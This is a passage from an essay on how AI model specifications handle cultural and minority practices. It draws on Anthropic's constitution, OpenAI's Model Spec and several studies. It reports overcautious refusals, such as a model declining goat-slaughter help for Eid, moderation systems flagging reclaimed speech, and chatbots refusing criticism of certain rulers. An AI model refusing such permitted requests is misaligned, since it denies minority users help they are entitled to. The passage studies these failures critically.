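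Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of claims minorities make. *External protections* limit the power of the wider society over the group, as when a law requiring animals to be stunned before slaughter exempts religious slaughter. *Internal restrictions* limit the freedom of the group's own members to question or abandon its customs, as when a community punishes people who leave the religion. He argues that liberals should accept external protections that make groups more equal and reject most internal restrictions.

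One useful test of a specification is whether it distinguishes between protecting members of a minority from majority norms and helping the minority restrict its own members. A model that explains the Eid sacrifice to a Muslim who wants to perform it protects him from a majority norm without restricting any other Muslim. But if a 19-year-old from a devout family asks how to tell her parents that she has stopped fasting, a model that declines out of respect for Islam would be helping to enforce an internal restriction. Both choices could pass as "cultural sensitivity", so a rule that only asks for sensitivity isn't enough.

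The distinction has limits. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that much pressure on women happens in private, within families, where it doesn't look like a formal restriction. A chat model often can't detect this pressure. If a husband asks how a good wife should behave in his tradition, the same answer might satisfy his curiosity or help him control someone.

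Kymlicka's distinction also concerns groups, their members and the wider society, so it doesn't cover the goat. It doesn't help much with infant circumcision either, because the child belongs to the group but hasn't chosen anything. For such cases, a specification needs a separate judgement about harm to those who can't consent, and that judgement should be the same for everyone. If a company would help a farmer kill a goat, the goat's interests alone can't justify refusing to help the man, although the lack of stunning might justify telling him how to reduce the goat's suffering.

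### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic used to train Claude on a list of standalone principles. It says it now also gives reasons, because it wants models to exercise judgement in situations nobody anticipated. In the January 2026 constitution, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good values applied in context to clear rules and decision procedures, but they keep a short list of absolute prohibitions for extreme harms such as help with biological weapons.

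In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith say that a model can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it, so Claude can explain the prayer said over a goat without being dishonest. They also want Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. For ambiguous requests, they suggest imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. Most people who ask how to slaughter a goat are presumably farmers, cooks, Muslims or curious people, and instructions for killing one quickly would be little help to the few who want to torment an animal.

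*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's hope that many people across ethical traditions would recognize Claude as "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". This standard is demanding, but it doesn't fully protect a small minority. Many people in many traditions could find a model sensible for declining to help with a practice that they all dislike.

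OpenAI relies more on ranked rules. OpenAI (2025), in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, gave every instruction one of five levels of authority:

| Level | Who or what can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI only |
| Developer | Developers |
| User | Developers and users, but only explicitly |
| Guideline | Developers and users, explicitly or through context |

OpenAI's example of a guideline is the advice to avoid swearing, which a user can override by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. For cultural requests, a rule's level may matter more than its wording. If caution about killing animals were a guideline, the man's mention of Eid could be enough to set it aside. If it were a user-level rule, he would have to ask the model explicitly to drop its caution, and if it were a root-level rule, he could not override it.

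OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October 29, 2026 revision, which reorganized the Spec around five values, including harm minimization and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Under the new text, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should raise considerations the user may have missed, then leave the decision to the user. This guidance closely fits the case of the man with diabetes who wants to fast. The model would tell him about the danger and the religious exemption, and would not decide for him. The guidance fits less well when the user's choice endangers someone else.

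OpenAI's guidelines for its GPT models make objectivity the default on contested questions. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what the user prefers, according to a Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, this is Overton pluralism by default and steerable pluralism on request. The ban on guessing protects a user with an Arabic name who isn't religious. It could also make the model miss obvious context when someone asks in Urdu how to prepare for Eid without saying they are Muslim.

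Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists new guidance on considering context carefully and a new default on following relevant social norms. These two additions could reduce that problem or make it worse, depending on which norms are treated as "relevant". For example, the norms of Himba villages and those of Instagram's largest markets lead to opposite judgments of the same photograph.

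### Four ways to write the rule

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance for companies on writing specifications and identified eight open problems. Companies can take at least four approaches to cultural difference, and can combine them. The rules in the table are invented.

| Approach | What it might look like for home slaughter | Main weakness |
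|---|---|---|
| General principle | "Help people follow their traditions when the risk to others is low." | The model decides what counts as a tradition and as a low risk. |
| Listed exemption | "Don't explain how to kill an animal, except for farming or hunting." | The list omits practices that its writers didn't think of. |
| Local policy | A halal cooking app instructs the model to explain slaughter in full. | It helps only the app's users, and "local" can come to mean the national majority. |
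| Publicly written constitution | Members of the public propose and vote on the rule. | Small minorities have few votes. |

Rules that rely on lists of prohibitions and exceptions have disadvantaged minority religions. In 1987, the city of Hialeah in Florida passed ordinances against animal sacrifice after a Santería church announced plans to open there. The ordinances still allowed almost every other kind of animal killing, including hunting and kosher slaughter. The US Supreme Court unanimously struck them down in 1993. Hialeah acted deliberately, but a company could exclude a minority practice by accident if the people writing its rules exempted only the kinds of killing they knew about. Meta's nudity rule, with its short list of exceptions, had a similar effect on the Himba.

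Local policies put the decision closer to people who know the practice, but they also let businesses restrict what users can get. OpenAI (2025) explained that it gives developers broad latitude because those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market". This argument is reasonable for restrictions that annoy most customers but much weaker for those that annoy 1% of them, since a supermarket whose recipe assistant refuses questions about Eid slaughter may never notice the lost business.

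In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals through Polis, an online tool for finding agreement. The researchers turned widely supported statements into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the publicly guided model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well on language and mathematics. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. These results are encouraging, but they come from one experiment with models that are now old, and a positive reframing can also avoid answering the question.

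The method makes it hard for small minorities to get their own proposals adopted. Muslims are about 1% of Americans, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about ten. The project also selected statements with support across different groups of opinion. This rule usefully screens out proposals that are hostile to a minority, but it will also tend to screen out proposals that matter a great deal to a group of ten and puzzle the other participants.

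Principles with broad support can also conflict over a practice that no voter had in mind. Anthropic (2023), a published comparison of the constitutions, includes a principle to choose the response that most encourages acceptance of people of different religions, and another to choose the one that is "as law abiding as possible". These conflict where the law restricts a religious practice, and a list of separate principles doesn't establish which takes priority. Asking Muslims, Santería practitioners and Himba people about the rules that affect them most would be more informative than surveying a larger national sample.

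### The goat under a narrow rule and a contextual one

Suppose a company writes a narrow rule against giving instructions for killing an animal. The model refuses the man with the goat, but it also refuses the smallholder who wants meat for the freezer and the hunter who has wounded a deer and wants to end its suffering. A matched-pair audit would find no gap between them, because the model refuses all three. If hunters and farmers complain and the company exempts hunting and farming, the model improves for most people who ask. The audit would then find a gap, because the model still refuses the man with the goat but now helps the other two, even though he is no worse off than before.

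A contextual rule might read: *Explain lawful ways to kill an animal for food or worship, including what reduces suffering and danger. Decline if the request shows a wish to cause pain. Do not ask users to prove their religion.*

To apply it, the model first looks for a purpose. The man has given one, and nothing he wrote suggests cruelty. Legality is harder to judge because he hasn't said where he lives. In the United States, federal law treats ritual slaughter as humane and lets owners slaughter animals for their own household, though a city may forbid it. In England, slaughter without stunning is lawful only in an approved slaughterhouse. The model could explain how to select the animal, perform the rite, butcher the carcass and cool the meat, say that the law on the cut varies, and ask which country he is in. If he says England, it should tell him about the slaughterhouse rule. It could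 add that some Muslim authorities accept stunning if the animal would have recovered from it.

Small changes to the request show whether the rule is working. If the man says that the goat is for the freezer, the model should leave out the prayer, add stunning, and keep most of the answer the same. If he asks how to make the killing last longer, the model should refuse, whether or not he mentions Eid. If he plans to slaughter the goat in an apartment, the model should explain why that is dangerous and suggest somewhere better. A company could publish these variations with the rule, and the model and outside auditors would learn much more from them than from the word "contextual".

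People can lie about being Muslim, but they gain almost nothing here, because a smallholder would get nearly the same instructions. False claims matter when a model gives religious users something it withholds from everyone else, such as instructions for preparing peyote. A company might reasonably want a narrower rule there.

### Testing an exemption for reclaimed slurs

The best test so far of whether a written definition changes a system's decisions comes from content moderation. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether eight systems could distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses of three slurs, using the 300 posts that members of the relevant communities had labelled. Four of the systems were built for moderation (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard), and four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B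 and WildChat).

The systems agreed poorly with the annotators' majority vote, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the anti-Black slur, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose models.

Some of this disagreement comes from the study's design. Annotators assumed that each post's writer belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models to do the same. A model that treated the writer as an outsider could reasonably reach a different answer. The annotators also agreed only weakly with each other, so even a good system would probably have missed some of the majority's labels. WildGuard is a tool for judging requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. These points make the low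 scores weaker evidence against the models, but they wouldn't justify a platform's use of WildGuard to moderate reclaimed speech.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service improved, while Llama 3.1 and WildChat got worse. The new prompt also told the general-purpose models to assume that the writer was a member of the group, and that assumption may explain their gains as much as the definitions do. The results for OpenAI's service are also hard to interpret because the paper describes it as returning only scores but also attributes written explanations to it.

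ShieldGemma is the most instructive case because it takes a written policy and outputs the probability that a text violates it. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the system's F1 score for recognizing reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest overall gain in the study. But the average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so much of the gain came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds.

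Chance and Chang call the drop uniform and conclude that ShieldGemma got no better at telling the two uses apart. Their averages suggest a small improvement, since scores for reclaimed posts fell by about twice as much, but averages can't settle the question because they don't show how individual posts moved relative to each other. A simple check would be to keep the original policy, raise the cut-off until ShieldGemma flags as many posts as it does with the new sentence, and see whether the new sentence still does better. The improved F1 is also less impressive than it looks, because about 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a system that called every post reclaimed would have an F1 of 0.74.

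The definitions changed the models' explanations more clearly than their decisions. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the new prompt, became the most distinctive word in the models' explanations for labeling posts with the anti-Black slur derogatory. Chance and Chang infer that the models repeat a definition's vocabulary whichever label they assign. The result is partly an artifact of counting words, because "this use is not reclamatory" is a good reason for labeling a post derogatory. Still, the explanations for the three slurs became more alike, and some apt descriptions, such as calling a use of the b-word affectionate, disappeared.

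Chance and Chang argue that Llama Guard and WildGuard can't be corrected this way because a company can't adjust their policy through the prompt. This seems too strong for Llama Guard, since whoever installs it can edit the list of categories in its prompt. But they are right that a platform can fix a bad rule only if it can find and change it. They recommend that human reviewers judge posts whose meaning depends on the writer, using rules that the affected communities help write.

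The results probably understate how much a written rule can help a chat model. A moderation filter processes a single post from a stranger, but a chat model can also use the rest of the conversation, where the man with the goat can explain what he is doing.

### Knowing a taboo and acting on it

A specification that requires a model to respect social norms also assumes that the model will apply what it knows about them. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* tested this with about 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories. For each taboo, the researchers could ask three kinds of question. The first is direct, such as whether you may give a green hat to a Chinese man. (In China, a green hat implies that the wearer's wife is unfaithful.) The second moves the question to a place where the taboo doesn't apply, such as Saudi Arabia, to test for oversensitivity.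 The third is a trap that hides the taboo in an ordinary request. For example, a user might ask for help choosing a message to go with the hat. The results below are for English, in percent.

| | Knew the taboo | Saw a taboo where there was none | Fell into the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 76 | 13 | 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 | 20 | 71 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77 | 21 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 29 | 82 |
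| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 11 | 87 |

Every model failed most of the traps, even those that knew roughly three-quarters of the taboos. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least likely to invent a taboo and the most likely of these five to miss one in practice. Violations were more common when the culture was closer to that of the language used, so unfamiliarity with distant cultures doesn't explain the failures. Newer models may well do better. The gap between knowing taboos and observing them may also be somewhat inflated, since GPT-4o generated the trap questions and judged the answers, though its judgements agreed well with people's (kappa of 0.85).

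When the researchers trained models on answers that explained taboos, the models learned more taboos and applied them better, but also became oversensitive. Adding questions and answers based on the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs, reduced the oversensitivity. Companies would probably face the same trade-off if they added warnings about what offends whom to a specification. A model that has learned hundreds of prohibitions may start to treat any mention of a culture as a reason for caution.

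The benchmark also doesn't settle whom a taboo binds. It separates national taboos from those of particular groups, such as the Tu people's rule against eating horse, mule and donkey meat. But a Tu man who likes donkey meat and asks for a recipe hasn't offended anyone. A warning about the taboo might be useful to a guest cooking for a Tu family, but giving the Tu man that warning would be a small internal restriction.

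### Vague rules and weak compliance

Critics of contextual rules can fairly object that phrases like "relevant social norms" don't settle any cases. If the people who write a specification can't agree on a case, the model has to resolve it during a conversation, and the user can't appeal. A narrow rule is at least predictable, and a user who dislikes it knows what to complain about. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes OpenAI's new examples because many have answers so obvious that they teach a model little about difficult cases.

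Better examples could make a specification less vague. Courts clarify vague standards such as "reasonable care" case by case, and a specification could do the same with pairs of hard cases. One pair could be the goat and the deer. Another could be two questions from a patient taking warfarin, one about dong quai and one about an over-the-counter painkiller. Each pair should come with a ruling and the reason for it. People from the relevant community should help write the pairs, because an outsider may not know which details change the meaning. Some vagueness would remain, but a company could defend fewer answers as consistent with its own document.

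A specification's wording may also have little effect on what models do. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' specifications, using the developers' own models as judges. It found inconsistencies throughout, including compliance gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests to measure how closely they follow it. Such tests would be much more useful for this question if they reported results by group.

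Abiri and Towfigh object that techniques such as constitutional training change what a model produces but not its underlying knowledge, which keeps the majority's outlook as the baseline. Their example is Google's Gemini, which produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers after Google instructed it to make its images more diverse. The instruction changed the images but did not teach the model when diversity was historically accurate. They conclude that the law should regulate models' training data and design as well as their outputs.

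The objection is largely right about omissions and errors, since a constitution can't supply missing knowledge of Tibetan medicine. But if a model can already explain how to slaughter a goat and refuses to, changing the written rule and then training the model on it can fix the problem without adding any knowledge. The objection therefore limits what a specification can achieve but doesn't make it pointless.

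A published rule also changes what counts as a mistake. If Meta's published nudity rule had included an exception for indigenous dress, removing the Himba picture would have been an error, and the user could have cited the exception on appeal.

### Cover for control within a group

Rules that defer to a culture can give more power to the people who speak for it. A company that makes an app for a religious community might instruct the model to discourage questions about contraception, or to describe homosexuality only as a sin. The company could call this respect for local values, but a gay teenager in that community would hear from one more authority what his parents already tell him.

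Kymlicka's distinction helps here, but it doesn't lead to a simple ban. A religious school may teach its own doctrine, and most liberals would let its study assistant do the same. The problem arises when a model keeps users from learning that other help exists. Askell and Carlsmith set a minimum that operators can't remove. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services if a life is at risk. OpenAI (2025) likewise committed to giving people easy access to safety-critical information in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but only encouraged outside developers to do the same.

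These minimums protect a person's ability to leave a restricted assistant for another one, but the teenager may not have another one if his parents control his phone. They also don't prevent subtler pressure, such as an assistant that answers every doubt by gently suggesting he speak to a religious leader. A stronger rule would let an app limit which subjects the model discusses, but would not let the app mislead users about the law, their health or what other members of their religion believe.

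This is less of a concern in a general-purpose assistant, because the person who asks should decide which tradition, if any, the answer follows. One Muslim woman might ask for a conservative ruling on divorce, and another for arguments against it. If a default is needed, it should be to describe the disagreement among Muslims, because presenting one faction's view as "the Islamic position" takes sides within the community.

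### Deference to governments that censor

Governments often claim to speak for a national culture, so a rule that respects local norms could end up enforcing their censorship. Some evidence suggests that models already do something similar. In July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board published a study of ten commercial models, covered in the Associated Press article *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (WGAU, 2026). Posing as a user in Australia, the Board made seven kinds of request, such as for a critical pamphlet, a limerick or reasons to join a protest. Overall, the models were much more likely to criticize authorities in places like Chile, Japan and the United Kingdom than in countries that punish such criticism, such as Cambodia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

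Claude, for example, agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or China's leader. Since Charles is also a king, a general reluctance to insult monarchs can't explain the difference. The Board could not determine the cause but suggested that the training data might contain hidden biases, or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. Nothing in the AP's account suggests that a written rule about culture was responsible, so although the study is a warning about where such a rule might lead, it isn't evidence that one has failed.

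Minorities would have the most to lose if models deferred to national norms. If Beijing defines Chinese norms, a model that respects them will not serve Uyghurs' interests, and DeepSeek's models already refuse many articles on subjects that China censors. Some deference does reflect what ordinary people think. Some Thai annotators, for example, considered criticism of the royal family harmful, though others disagreed. But their views are a poor reason for a model to refuse requests for such criticism from users in other countries.

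A specification can separate culture from government fairly cleanly by stating that criticism of rulers and officials never falls under a cultural exemption in any country. It can also distinguish the place a request is about from the place where the user lives. Thai law has no authority over a pamphlet written in Australia. In Thailand, insulting the king can bring up to fifteen years in prison per offence, so the model could warn a user there about the law and then let them decide, as it would with a risky herb.

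The difficult case is a law that binds the company itself. OpenAI (2025) ruled out letting localization override anything above a guideline in its own consumer products, except to comply with the law. It promised to be open about significant changes of this kind, especially when they could affect fundamental human rights. Mowshowitz found these high-level commitments unchanged in the October 2026 version. Openness is a safeguard because users who know that a law caused a refusal won't mistake it for a fact about their culture or a judgement on their request. OpenAI could make its promise checkable by publishing, for each country, which subjects it restricts and which law requires each restriction. Outsiders could then repeat the Oversight Board's test and check whether the refusals occur only in the countries that require them.
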